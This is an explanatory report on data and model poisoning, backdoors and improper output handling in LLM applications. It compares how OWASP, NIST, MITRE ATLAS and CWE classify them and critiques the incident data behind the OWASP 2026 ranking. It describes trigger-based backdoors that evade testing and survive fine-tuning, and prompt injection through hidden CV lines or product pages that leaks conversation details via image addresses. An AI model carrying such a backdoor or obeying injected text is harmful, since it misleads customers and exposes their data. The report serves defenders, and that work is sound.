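# Data poisoning, model poisoning and improper output handling in language models: the evidence and how evaluations treat it

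## What data poisoning, model poisoning and improper output handling are

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. Data poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Model poisoning means tampering with the weights directly, or distributing a model with altered weights. Improper output handling is a flaw in the software around a model, where that software passes the model's text to another program without first validating, encoding or restricting it.

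Security guides discuss data poisoning, model poisoning and improper output handling together, although they enter a system at quite different points and different people can fix them. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance, lists them in neighbouring entries in its 2025 Top 10 for LLM Applications, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* and *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*. The 2026 edition ranks poisoning fifth and output handling last, according to SC Media's rundown.

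### From web text to a shop's help page

An online furniture shop, for example, might want an assistant to answer customers' questions about deliveries and returns. The shop would take a model that a laboratory has released, adjust it, and connect it to its website.

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage, and it mostly uses text that somebody has collected from the web. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. Nobody can read that much, so an attacker who publishes web pages has a fair chance of getting text into the training data, which is one form of data poisoning. Another form targets datasets that are only lists of web addresses. An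 attacker may be able to buy a listed domain and replace its content before the next developer downloads it.

After pretraining, a model can continue text fluently but would be poor at answering a shop's customers. The developer then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on smaller, chosen datasets, such as example answers and people's ratings of competing replies. Attackers can poison the data at this stage too, because developers may gather it from many contributors. The shop faces the same risk if it later fine-tunes the model on its old customer chats, because the training data would include messages from anyone who wrote to the shop.

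The laboratory then publishes the weights, and the shop downloads a copy from a public repository. Model poisoning can happen here if someone has altered the weights and uploaded them under a plausible name. OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats*, a chapter of an open online guide to AI security, also counts changes an intruder makes to the weights in a developer's storage as model poisoning. OWASP warns that some model file formats can also carry ordinary malicious code, which runs when someone loads the file, regardless of what the model would write.

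The last stage is deployment. The shop's programmers write software that sends each question to the model, along with instructions and the shop's policy documents, and then shows the reply on a web page or uses it to look up an order or draft an email. Improper output handling is a flaw in this software, and it can occur without bad data or altered weights.

The boundary between data poisoning and model poisoning is less clear than these definitions suggest. If a supplier trains a model on poisoned data and the shop downloads it, the shop has received a tampered model even though nobody edited the weights directly. OWASP AI Exchange calls this supply-chain model poisoning, whichever method the attacker used. Vassilev and colleagues instead classify attacks by what the attacker controls, which is part of the training data in data poisoning and the model's parameters in model poisoning. Their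 classification is more useful for judging how hard an attack is, since publishing a web page is much easier than breaking into a laboratory's storage.

### What the attacker wants, and why a backdoor is hard to see

The crudest poisoning attacks aim to make a model worse at everything. Vassilev and colleagues trace this aim to early attacks on spam filters, in which researchers fed the filter spam padded with words from legitimate mail so that it began to block legitimate messages too. Such damage usually shows up quickly because standard measures of accuracy fall.

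A narrower aim is to bias or falsify a model's answers on one subject. Someone might fill web pages with the claim that the shop's oak tables have a toxic varnish, in the hope that a model trained on those pages will repeat it. Overall test scores would hardly change, but a tester who asked about the tables would see the problem. Guides classify this case differently. OWASP AI Exchange puts planted falsehoods under "sabotage" because they surface in response to normal questions, while Vassilev and colleagues use the term "targeted poisoning" for changes that affect only chosen queries. An honest mistake on a web page could lead to the same answer, but it would not be an attack because no one intended to mislead.

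A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which may be a word, a string or a situation. Poisoned training examples pair the trigger with the behaviour the attacker wants, and the model learns this pairing as it would any other pattern in the data. Without the trigger, the model answers much as it would have without the poisoning.

Experiments on backdoors often use two measures. The attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the model shows the planted behaviour. The poisoning rate is the share of all training data that is poisoned. A thousand poisoned documents give a poisoning rate of 0.1% in a collection of a million documents and 0.0001% in a collection of a billion. A larger dataset protects a model if the attack's success depends on the poisoning rate, but not if it depends on the absolute number of poisoned documents.

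Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because normal messages rarely contain the trigger. If a normal message contains it with probability *p*, a tester who tries *n* messages has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of meeting it at least once. For a trigger that appears in one message in ten million, the chance is about 0.1% with 10,000 test messages. Even if the trigger did appear, the tester would see one strange answer among 10,000 and might well put it down to chance. The attacker chooses the trigger and can make *p* as small as the attack allows. Vassilev and colleagues include rarity in their definition of a trojan, a near-synonym for a backdoor, because users would grow suspicious if the trigger were common in normal operation.

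Inspecting the model directly does not help a reviewer much further. The behaviour has no source code, and, as OWASP AI Exchange points out, people cannot interpret the weights by looking at them. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a finding that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. For example, a model that turns formal whenever a message opens with "Dear Sir" has also learned to react to a trigger, though a harmless one.

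The shop also cannot count on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that backdoors in pretrained models can persist through later fine-tuning and additional safety training. A likely reason is that the shop's old chats do not contain the trigger, so they do not train the model to respond to it differently.

### When the model is right and the application is wrong

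When one program passes text to another, the receiving program, called the sink, may act on part of that text. A browser reads certain marks as formatting or code, and when it finds the address of an image, it contacts the server at that address. A database runs text as a query. Command shells, file paths and email templates raise the same problem. MITRE's *CWE-1426*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, places the fault in the product that calls the model and fails to check its output. The entry assumes that the product's makers cannot directly control that output.

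Improper output handling is a flaw in the application, and it can occur even when the model's answer is correct and nobody is attacking. For example, a customer might ask a shop's assistant how to put a word in bold in a product review. The review form accepts HTML, the markup language of web pages, so the model correctly answers that the customer should type `<b>` before the word and `</b>` after it. The shop's software pastes this reply into the help page unchanged, and the browser treats the tags as formatting, so the customer sees some bold words but no tags. This does no damage, but the application is vulnerable because a script in a reply would also run in the customer's browser. The remedy is output encoding, in which the software replaces the angle brackets, before display, with codes that a browser shows as plain characters.

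Now suppose the shop has fixed its page but has downloaded a poisoned model. When customers ask about one particular sofa, the model tells them they have 7 days to return it, although the shop's policy gives them 30. The page encodes the reply correctly, but customers still see the wrong return period. If the model produced a script instead, customers would see a line of odd characters and the script would not run. OWASP also distinguishes improper output handling, which concerns what happens to the text before it goes to another component, from overreliance, which is undue trust in the accuracy of an answer.

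Testing the model alone therefore cannot find the fault in the help page, because "the model is not the system", as OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* puts it. A review of the page's code cannot find the false return policy either.

Encoding does not suit every sink. If the shop's staff can query the order database in plain language, the model's output is a database query that has to run for the feature to work. OWASP describes a user who asks such a system for a query that deletes every table. The model may write a working one, so the protection has to come from a restriction on the sink, such as a database account that can read records but not delete them. MITRE similarly advises running the generative component without privileges because nobody can trust its output.

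### Prompt injection as a source of unsafe text

Prompt injection is text that a model reads while in use and wrongly follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One applicant has hidden a line in their CV asking for approval, and the model complies. The model has no separate channel for instructions; it predicts the next token from all the text in the prompt.

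Databases once had a comparable problem, SQL injection, in which text typed into a form ended up running as part of a query. Parameterised queries solved it by having the programmer fix the command in advance, so that the database treats any later input only as data. David C argues that prompt injection may never have as complete a fix, because a language model does not separate commands from data internally.

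Prompt injection doesn't change a model's weights, so once the hidden line is removed from the CV, the next run is clean. But a poisoned model has the fault in every conversation and every copy. Tampering with stored documents falls between the two. OWASP AI Exchange's *Runtime conventional security threats* describes a support system whose agents share a store of product knowledge. An attacker sends a request containing an invented return policy, one agent saves a summary of it, and other agents repeat the policy to customers until someone deletes the entry. The guide calls this very similar to data poisoning, but no training takes place, so the term is better kept for data that a model learns from.

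Both prompt injection and poisoning can make a model produce text that an unsafe sink then acts on. Suppose a supplier's product page contains a hidden instruction, and a shop's assistant reads the page while helping a customer. The assistant's reply may include the address of an image on the attacker's server, with details from the conversation in the address. If the shop's help page displays images from any server, the customer's browser requests the image and sends those details to the attacker. A backdoored model could produce the same address when its trigger appears in the input, without a hidden instruction. In either case, the shop can prevent this leak by refusing to load images from unknown servers, even if it doesn't know where the text came from.

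The overlap between prompt injection and improper output handling confuses the record of real flaws. Another NCSC post lists unintended consequences in systems that accept unchecked input from a model among the effects of prompt injection, which describes improper output handling from the attacker's side. MITRE observes that many vulnerabilities reported as prompt injection look like ordinary injection flaws where the input comes from a model.

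### Who can fix what

Whoever collects the data is best placed to track its provenance, meaning its documented origin and history. A collector who publishes a list of web addresses can also publish a cryptographic hash for each item, a short fingerprint that changes if the content does. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that developers check these hashes on download. The check catches a page that somebody replaced after the collector saw it, but not one that was already poisoned.

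The model developer can filter the data, restrict access to it and protect the weights, though Vassilev and colleagues say that finding poisoned samples in a very large collection may be very difficult. The distributor can sign model files and scan them for malicious code. A valid signature shows only that the file is the one its publisher signed, so the shop still has to decide whether to trust the publisher.

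Application developers are responsible for fixing improper output handling, and nobody upstream can do it for them. OWASP AI Exchange assigns output handling to the customer even for a rented model that the supplier runs.

The shop has weaker tools against poisoning. It cannot prevent someone from altering the weights before it receives the model, so it can only choose its sources carefully or try to repair the model afterward. OWASP AI Exchange suggests pruning parts of the network that the task does not need, or retraining on clean data. It describes one retraining method that removed backdoors with about 0.1% as much clean data as the original training used. Its speed figure for that method comes from MNIST, a small collection of images of handwritten digits, and may not hold for language models. The backdoors that survived fine-tuning are another reason for caution. It is sounder for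 the shop to follow the recommendation of Vassilev and colleagues to treat the model as an untrusted component and design the application so that attacker-controlled output can do little harm.

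## How security guidance classes and ranks the three vulnerabilities

A shop that wants to check its assistant against published advice will probably start with the OWASP list. The list has no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers treat it as a baseline, according to Respan (2026), which sells testing tools for AI applications. The entries for poisoning and output handling have a different number and a somewhat different scope in each of the three editions OWASP has published so far.

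### Three editions and three meanings of "LLM05"

A team of nearly 500 experts produced the first list (OWASP, 2023) by writing up 43 threats and voting in several rounds until ten remained. The 2025 edition came out in November 2024 and the current one in August 2026.

| Edition | Poisoning | Output handling | What LLM05 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (version 1.1, 16 October 2023) | LLM03 Training Data Poisoning | LLM02 Insecure Output Handling | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
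| 2025 (18 November 2024) | LLM04 Data and Model Poisoning | LLM05 Improper Output Handling | Improper Output Handling |
| 2026 (3 August 2026) | LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | LLM10 Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning |

The change from 2025 to 2026 is the most likely to mislead. A test report from spring 2026 that records a failure under LLM05 probably concerns a web page that runs whatever the model writes. A report from that autumn with the same number probably concerns tampered data or weights, which a different team would have to fix. LLM04 has also changed, from denial of service in 2023 to poisoning in 2025 and supply chain now.

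The vulnerabilities' names stay in use rather longer than their numbers. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, for instance, gives its advice under the 2023 name, insecure output handling. Its recommendations, such as never passing a model's output straight to a command shell, apply under any edition.

### What the poisoning entry covers

OWASP's 2023 entry was already broader than its title suggests. It covered pretraining data, fine-tuning data and embedding data, which is text converted into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. In 2025, OWASP changed the title to Data and Model Poisoning and added warnings about finished models that people download from shared repositories and about malicious code in the model files.

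The 2025 text still defines only data poisoning. It mentions direct editing of the weights, the clearest form of model poisoning, only in a reference to a demonstration by the company Mithril Security.

The 2026 entry, as Respan summarises it, covers any point where a system takes in, transforms, retrieves or reuses data, as well as the distribution of models. OWASP has added "fine-tuning subversion", in which someone uses fine-tuning to remove a model's safety behaviour or install a trigger. The attacker may be the person running the training, in which case checking where the data came from would not help much.

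OWASP's category also includes accidents. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a guide from a security company, quotes the 2026 definition, which covers manipulation by "an adversary (or unsafe process)". The 2025 entry also included unverified training data that makes a model's answers biased. Under either edition, a shop that fine-tuned its assistant on old chats full of staff errors could have a poisoning problem even if nobody attacked it.

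Poisoning has fallen from third place to fourth and then fifth, but the latest drop is not evidence that the risk has declined. Lambros and Wilson (2026), who lead the OWASP project, describe how the new ranking combines an expert vote with data on reported incidents in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, which is not an official release. They could not estimate what share of poisoning incidents their method would find, so the vote alone determined poisoning's place. They also found that its plausible positions overlap with those of excessive agency (giving a model more permissions or autonomy than it needs) and supply chain. Poisoning and supply chain each moved down one place, and the order between them means little.

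### What the output handling entry covers

Between 2023 and 2025, OWASP replaced "insecure" with "improper" but otherwise hardly changed its definition of this flaw. Its 2023 examples were a command shell that runs the model's output and a browser that interprets it as code, and in 2025 it added database queries, file paths and email templates. It also expanded its list of remedies from three to seven, adding encoding suited to where the output is used and parameterised queries for databases. The new list was more useful to developers, because the original advice to encode output would not have helped them with a file path.

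The 2026 edition also names as sinks terminals and programming tools that interpret control sequences, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a company that makes security scanners. A terminal is the text window in which programmers type commands, and control sequences are runs of characters that control the window instead of appearing in it. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa*, a security researcher's post, describes tests in which such sequences in a model's reply could hide text, clear the screen or copy something to the clipboard. A programmer whose coding assistant runs in a terminal might therefore see only part of what the assistant wrote. This is the same flaw as the shop's unencoded HTML tags, except that a different program interprets the text.

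Invicti also lists displays that automatically fetch outside content named in the model's output, as in the leak through an image address. In 2023 OWASP described a nearly identical leak as a prompt injection scenario, which shows how the boundaries between its categories have shifted. Both labels are correct, because the leak combines prompt injection with improper output handling.

A third addition, according to Respan, is insecure code that programming assistants write at scale. It fits less well because code can pass every format check and still contain a security hole. Encoding and validation don't catch such holes, so someone has to review the code.

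The output handling entry fell from second place to fifth and then to tenth, while its scope grew. Invicti says the latest drop happened because everything above it became more urgent, but this is a guess about why people voted as they did. The analysis by Lambros and Wilson provides stronger evidence for part of the fall. They generated thousands of plausible rankings from the votes and the data, and output handling reached the top five in fewer than one in twenty. They could not separate the last four entries from one another and decline to order them, although the published list does. Their method places output handling in the bottom group but gives no reason to rank it tenth rather than seventh.

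### Cases that fit more than one entry

OWASP's entries describe different kinds of thing. Poisoning is mostly an attack, improper output handling is a software fault, the supply chain is a route by which problems enter a system, and misinformation is a bad result. One incident can involve all four, so some cases will fit several entries however carefully OWASP words the definitions.

In 2025, OWASP discussed malicious code in model files under poisoning, using the example of pickling, a way of saving Python objects. Because the code runs when the file is loaded, a file scanner may detect it, but testing the model's answers cannot.

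The 2026 supply chain entry seems to fit it better. Respan describes that entry as covering the failure of trust when a model artifact, such as a published set of weights, is not what its publisher claimed. SC Media lists tampering and malicious replacement among the attacks it covers. However, a file with altered weights fits both this entry and the poisoning entry. A developer can distinguish the two by asking what needs fixing. The supply chain entry deals with how the organization came to trust the file, and the poisoning entry deals with what somebody did to the model.

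**Poisoned retrieval stores.** Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. Anyone who can write to the collection can change the answers without altering the training data or the model's weights. Vectra AI cites the PoisonedRAG experiments, in which adding five malicious texts per target question to a store of millions of texts produced an attack success rate of 90%.

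OWASP covers this in two entries. Its poisoning entry has mentioned embedding data since 2023 and, according to Respan, now includes retrieval. OWASP added a separate entry on vector and embedding weaknesses in 2025, and SC Media says the current version also covers poisoned retrieval results. When Lambros and Wilson had language models sort incident reports into the OWASP entries, they estimated that only about 13% of the reports filed under vector weaknesses belonged there. They gave confusion with poisoning as one reason.

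The shop can repair the damage by deleting the document. In its 2025 advice on poisoning, OWASP recommends keeping information supplied by users in a vector database for a similar reason, since developers can correct it there without retraining the model. Poisoned information is then easier to remove, but the shop has to monitor who can write to the database.

**Poisoned agent memory.** An agent is a model that an application allows to call tools and act over several steps. Some agents keep notes from one conversation to the next, like the support agents that repeated an invented return policy. Lambros and Wilson report that experts ranked "persistent memory poisoning" fourth among 20 candidate risks for the 2026 list, yet the working group left it out of the published ten.

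OWASP lists memory poisoning in its separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, so that omission does not imply a low rating. The agentic list was first published on 9 December 2025, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. Invicti explains that the LLM list applies when the model is a component inside an application, and the agentic list applies when the model acts with tools and memory of its own. Once the shop's assistant can issue refunds and remember customers, its developers would need both lists. However, Respan says the 2026 prompt injection entry covers instructions that persist in memory, so a planted instruction and a planted falsehood in the same memory could come under different lists.

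**Invented package names.** Programmers build software largely from packages, which are bundles of code that other people publish. A coding assistant sometimes recommends a package that does not exist. An attacker can publish malware under that name and wait for someone to install it. One headline among OWASP's references calls such packages "poisoned", but no one has tampered with the model or its training data.

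In 2025 OWASP listed a model inventing a package name as a scenario under Improper Output Handling. According to Respan's summary, the 2026 edition separates unsafe use of output (improper output handling) from wrong output (misinformation). By that rule, the invented name is misinformation, and a script that installs the package without checking it is improper output handling. If a programmer reads the suggestion and types the install command by hand, the model's text has not passed directly to another program, and the 2023 category of overreliance describes the case better than either current category.

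### How other schemes file the same attack

Other schemes avoid some of these overlaps because they sort only one kind of thing. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues sorts only attacks. Vectra AI's summary of it lists poisoning alongside evasion, which means fooling a finished model with crafted input, and privacy attacks, which extract information from the model. NIST divides poisoning more finely than OWASP. For example, it has a class for clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts training examples but leaves their labels alone, so a search for wrong labels finds nothing. A poisoned retrieval store does not meet NIST's definition of either data poisoning or model poisoning.

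"Model poisoning" also has a narrower meaning in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by sending in updates to its weights. There, it means sending malicious updates. Vectra AI calls conflating this with data poisoning a factual error and notes that OWASP separates the two in another list, its draft 2023 Machine Learning Security Top 10.

MITRE ATLAS catalogues what attackers do, arranged by the purpose of each step. It gives separate numbers to making a poisoned model and publishing one, and it also covers poisoning of training data, retrieval stores and the context that an agent reads. Each technique is labelled "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized" according to its maturity. According to Vectra AI, the July 2026 release labels training data poisoning as realized and retrieval poisoning as demonstrated. These labels show how mature a technique is, which an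 OWASP rank does not, but they don't show how often an attack happens. ATLAS numbers can change between releases, as OWASP's can. In the July 2026 release, MITRE merged three older techniques for publishing poisoned datasets, models and agent tools into one, AML.T0115.

CWE-1426, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, is close to OWASP's output handling entry and does not cover how the model came to produce the output. The agentic list is closer in style to the LLM list. According to the short definitions reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, ASI04 covers tampered models and tools, ASI05 covers agents that generate or execute an attacker's code, and ASI06 covers lasting corruption of memory or retrieval stores.

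One attack illustrates how much the schemes differ. Suppose an attacker edits a released model's weights so that the model writes a script whenever a trigger appears, then uploads the altered model under a plausible name. The shop downloads it, a customer's message happens to contain the trigger, and the shop's help page runs the script in the customer's browser. The table gives the closest match in each scheme for the altered model and for the faulty page.

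| Scheme | The model with altered weights | The page that runs the script |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP list, 2023 | LLM05 Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (the poisoning entry covers only data) | LLM02 Insecure Output Handling |
| OWASP list, 2025 | LLM04 Data and Model Poisoning, with LLM03 Supply Chain for the download | LLM05 Improper Output Handling |
| OWASP list, 2026 | LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning, with LLM04 Supply Chain for the download | LLM10 Improper Output Handling |
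| NIST AI 100-2, 2025 | Model poisoning | No class, because the taxonomy sorts attacks |
| MITRE ATLAS, July 2026 | AML.T0018.000 Poison AI Model, then AML.T0115.001 for publishing it | No technique for the missing check, because ATLAS lists attackers' actions |
| MITRE CWE | CWE-1426 does not apply | CWE-1426 |
| OWASP agentic list, December 2025 | ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution, if the assistant acts as an agent |

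A team that used only the NIST taxonomy could describe the altered model precisely but would have no entry for the fault in its own page. With only CWE-1426, it would have an entry for that fault but none for the altered model. OWASP (2026) maps its current list to NIST, ATLAS, CWE and the agentic list, which helps teams move between them. But the mapping is coarse in places. For poisoning, it links to ATLAS only at the level of broad purposes, as Vectra AI notes, so readers can't use it to identify which technique applies.

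### What a ranked list is good for

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* explains that OWASP intends the list to help developers and security staff decide what to work on. The list does that well. OWASP (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads of the new edition within 48 hours. A developer who had never thought of a model's reply as untrusted input would learn to do so from a few minutes with the output handling entry.

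Security teams also use the list to test deployments and to document risks for auditors and boards, according to CyberSaint, but it suits these purposes less well. An entry names a risk and suggests remedies, but it does not specify how many tests to run, which part of the system to test, or what result counts as a pass. OWASP publishes separate documents on testing, including an AI Testing Guide and a guide to red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its faults).

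The ranks also do not measure how often each vulnerability occurs. For example, incident data played no direct part in placing poisoning fifth. Vectra AI searched several large industry surveys for a figure on how common data poisoning is and found none. Nor do the ranks determine what a particular application should fix first. If the shop's help page displays replies without encoding them, the shop should fix that first, even though the flaw is now last on the list, because the repair takes little work and the shop can make it without relying on anyone else.

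The list also doesn't show that its entries need different kinds of access to test. Respan points out that a tester can examine some risks just by talking to the assistant, but testing for poisoning and supply chain risks requires seeing how the developers gathered the data, built the model and stored it. A tester who has only chatted with the shop's assistant may honestly report that nothing went wrong, and a manager may take this as a pass on all ten entries. Respan advises marking whatever the tests did not cover as untested and writing the edition year beside every number.

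## What databases of reported incidents show and miss

A vote records what experts worry about, which may differ from what goes wrong in practice. Lambros and Wilson compared the two for the 2026 OWASP list by sorting several thousand public incident reports into its categories. The comparison is informative about some risks, such as misinformation, but reveals little about how common poisoning or improper output handling is.

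### The reports and their labels

Lambros and Wilson started with 7,714 reports from four public databases. Three of these list software vulnerabilities: CVE, a shared catalogue that gives each publicly known flaw its own number; GHSA, a collection of security advisories from the code-hosting company GitHub; and OSV, which covers open-source software. The fourth, AIAAIC, gathers news of harms and controversies involving AI, such as deepfakes and biased algorithms. In the end, 6,639 reports had a usable label, and all but 342 of those came from the vulnerability databases.

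Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) separately assigned each report to one of 20 candidate risks or marked it as out of scope. The candidates were the ten entries of the 2025 list, six new risks, and four narrower ones that the working group folded into broader entries. Each report counted towards only one risk. A report of the leak through an image address, which combines prompt injection with improper output handling, would therefore add to only one of those two counts.

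People then verified 323 of the models' labels by hand, all on reports from the vulnerability databases. One reviewer also labelled 1,200 reports from their text alone, then saw the models' votes and made a final decision on each. The reviewer's first label differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time, but the final decision overruled the consensus on only 553 reports, or 46%. So in roughly 350 cases the reviewer apparently dropped the first label after seeing the models' votes. Lambros and Wilson attribute the disagreement to ambiguous categories. That may be right, but with a single reviewer nobody can tell how much of it came from mistakes by the models or by the reviewer.

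Their account of irrelevant reports is also inconsistent. They state that the models' consensus placed 2,394 reports out of scope, many of them about topics such as face recognition or hiring software. Later they write that the classifier behind the 2026 ranking never used that label and put every report into some category. If the later statement is correct, the raw counts include many irrelevant reports, because the reviewer found that about 38% of the 1,200 reports belonged in no category.

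### Precision, recall and the corrected count

Lambros and Wilson needed two measures for each category to correct for labelling errors. Precision is the share of reports given a category's label that belong in that category. Recall is the share of reports belonging in a category that the models found. Precision ranged from 93% for prompt injection and supply chain to 13% for vector and embedding weaknesses.

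Suppose the models give 100 reports a label that has 13% precision. About 13 of those reports truly belong there. Suppose also that recall is one half. Then the 13 are only half of the true cases in the collection, and the estimate rises to 26. In general:

estimated true reports = labelled reports × precision ÷ recall

Precision and recall cannot exceed 1, so correcting for precision can only lower a count and correcting for recall can only raise it. The estimate is higher than the raw count only if precision is higher than recall. Lambros and Wilson write that categories with low precision get "large upward corrections", but by their own definitions low precision lowers the estimate.

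The correction for recall can be very large. For 16 of the 20 candidates, the study had no direct measurement of recall or precision among the AIAAIC reports, so it assumed recall of around 1% and average precision of 50%. With those values, ten labelled reports become an estimated 500. The statistical model rightly treats both figures as uncertain and carries that uncertainty through to the result, but this leaves most risks with ten or more plausible places in the ranking by incidents.

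### Three parts vote to one part data

The expert part of the ranking came from a survey in which about 29 people scored each candidate risk for importance. Lambros and Wilson put the survey ranks and the corrected incident rates on a common scale, then gave the ranks three-quarters of the weight and the rates one quarter. They repeated this 16,000 times, using different plausible values for both each time, to see how much each risk's position changed.

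According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project leaders chose these weights because the list is meant to express a consensus, and they did not want one noisy year of incident data to overturn practitioners' judgment. Incident data, with a quarter of the weight, can still noticeably change a risk's position on the list when it differs greatly from the vote.

This seems sensible given the quality of the data, but it makes the ranking depend heavily on a small survey. With about 29 responses, a few people changing their minds could plausibly reorder risks that are close together. OWASP credits "hundreds" of experts with contributing to the edition, but that presumably includes people who drafted and reviewed the text. Lambros and Wilson also acknowledge that voters may be swayed by their recent reading and by the previous year's list.

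### Why there is no usable count for poisoning

The vote alone determined the places of poisoning, vector weaknesses and unbounded consumption (letting users run up excessive computing costs). The reports for each came almost entirely from one of the two groups of sources, either the vulnerability databases or AIAAIC, so Lambros and Wilson could not cross-check recall between the two groups. The three-to-one balance did not determine these three places, although the project leaders told ReversingLabs that it determined every place on the list.

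Without recall, the formula gives almost no information. If the models had labelled 100 reports as poisoning and 80 of those labels were correct, the collection would contain about 89 true cases at 90% recall and 1,600 at 5% recall.

The models often confused poisoning with vector weaknesses, so they probably missed some poisoning cases by filing them under vector weaknesses. Fine-tuning subversion, which OWASP has since merged into the poisoning entry, was a separate candidate in this analysis. Its estimated precision is 33%, with a plausible range from 3% to 78%, and rests on a single checked label.

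Even a perfect measurement of recall would cover only reported incidents, and a hidden backdoor is unlikely to be among them. In the example of the poisoned assistant that tells customers they have 7 days to return a particular sofa, a customer has to ask about that sofa and someone has to notice that the answer is wrong. Even then, the shop's staff would probably apologise, honour the actual 30-day return period and assume the model had made an ordinary mistake. A public record would exist only if someone traced the answer to tampering and reported it to a database that accepts such cases.

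The losses at each step multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a backdoor activates 1,000 times. If users notice one activation in ten, investigators trace one in fifty of those to tampering, and half the traced cases reach a public database, the result is one record.

MITRE has noticed a similar problem with another AI weakness, insecure settings for how a model generates text. CVE Find's *CWE-1434 Detail*, a copy of MITRE's entry, says this weakness may be under-reported because reports tend to focus on the harm rather than its cause, and researchers without access to the source code and the environment may never find the cause. A backdoor is even harder to identify, since a researcher with full access to the weights still cannot read the planted behaviour in them.

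The format of vulnerability records probably makes this worse. A typical record names a product and the affected versions, so users know when to update. A doctored copy of a model in a public repository fits this format poorly, because there may be no corrected version to install and the repository can delete the file.

A low count could also mean that attacks are rare, or that defences work. OWASP favours the second explanation for prompt injection, arguing in its 2026 list, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, that "teams fight injection hard" and that fewer clean exploits therefore reach public databases. This argument is harder to make for poisoning. Teams that block prompt injections will usually have seen some of them, but a team may notice nothing unusual when its model contains a working backdoor. It is therefore impossible to tell from public records whether poisoning is rare or often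 goes undetected.

### Output handling flaws under older names

Improper output handling is easier to count because a researcher can reproduce the flaw, the developer can fix it in a particular version, and the two can publish an advisory. The models also labelled it fairly well, with precision of at least 50%, as they did for 16 of the 20 candidates.

The low rank of improper output handling is still weak evidence that such flaws are rare. The vote made up three-quarters of the weight in every ranking Lambros and Wilson simulated, and even so, their simulations did not separate output handling from the three entries just above it.

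Some output handling flaws may also be missing from the count because people report them under older names. If the shop's help page runs a script from the assistant's reply, a security researcher would call this cross-site scripting, in which a website delivers an attacker's script to a visitor's browser. If a command shell runs the reply, the older name is command injection.

MITRE encourages analysts to use the older names. It advises against using CWE-1426, its label for unvalidated AI output, for real vulnerabilities, because people often misinterpret the label and its definition may change. It suggests alternatives such as command injection, and asks analysts to check whether the root cause is a well-known weakness, as it often will be for this kind of flaw.

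Some organisations use the newer label, CWE-1426, anyway. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, part of a public vulnerability database, includes a flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code that was published in November 2025. The flaw carries both CWE-1426 and a more general label for failed protections. A search for CWE-1426 would find this flaw but miss any that analysts had filed only as cross-site scripting or command injection.

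The three models sorted the reports by their text, so an older label would not necessarily have caused errors. Lambros and Wilson found the vulnerability reports by searching for AI-related keywords, however, so they would have missed an advisory about cross-site scripting in a shop's chat window if it never mentioned AI. An advisory that mentioned a malicious prompt might have been included but labelled as prompt injection. The recall correction should make up for reports lost to that label, provided the reviewer labelled them correctly. It cannot make up for reports that the search missed, and the analysis does not estimate how many there are.

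### Weak agreement and a "robust" ranking

Lambros and Wilson used a weighted version of Cohen's kappa to measure how well the experts' ranking matched the ranking by incidents. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The weighted version penalises large differences in rank more than small ones. Kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Since the interval includes zero, the two rankings may agree no better than chance. The calculation covers only the 17 candidates they could measure, so it is not evidence for or against the experts' view of poisoning.

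Some risks ranked very differently in the expert vote and in the incident data. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote but twelfth by incidents, persistent memory poisoning ranked fourth but sixteenth by incidents, and misinformation ranked thirteenth but second by incidents.

Lambros and Wilson offer an explanation for each. They suggest that defences reduce the number of successful prompt injections, that AIAAIC contains many reports of deepfakes and disinformation, and that memory poisoning is too new to have produced many reported incidents. These explanations are plausible, but Lambros and Wilson proposed them after seeing the results and did not test them. If a shortage of incidents can mean either good defences or a new threat, it is hard to say what pattern of incidents would have been evidence against the experts' views.

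Lambros and Wilson nevertheless call the expert ranking robust, based on a comparison of classifiers. Four language models relabelled the evaluation reports, and none beat the original classifier under a rule fixed in advance. The original had a balanced accuracy (recall averaged across categories, so that rare ones count as much as common ones) of 0.863, and the best of the four, Llama 405B, reached 0.744. Lambros and Wilson also ranked the categories by incidence, first using the original classifier's labels and then the human reviewer's. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.918, where 1 means an identical order.

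This supports a narrower claim than "robust" suggests: swapping in one of these classifiers would not have changed the ranking by incidents. It doesn't show that the experts ranked the risks correctly, and the blended ranking could hardly have moved far from their vote anyway, because the vote makes up three-quarters of it. The test is also weaker because three of the four alternative models, Llama 405B, Qwen 235B and DeepSeek V3, had already labelled the collection, and only Mistral Large was new. All four date from 2024 or 2025, so a current model might do better.

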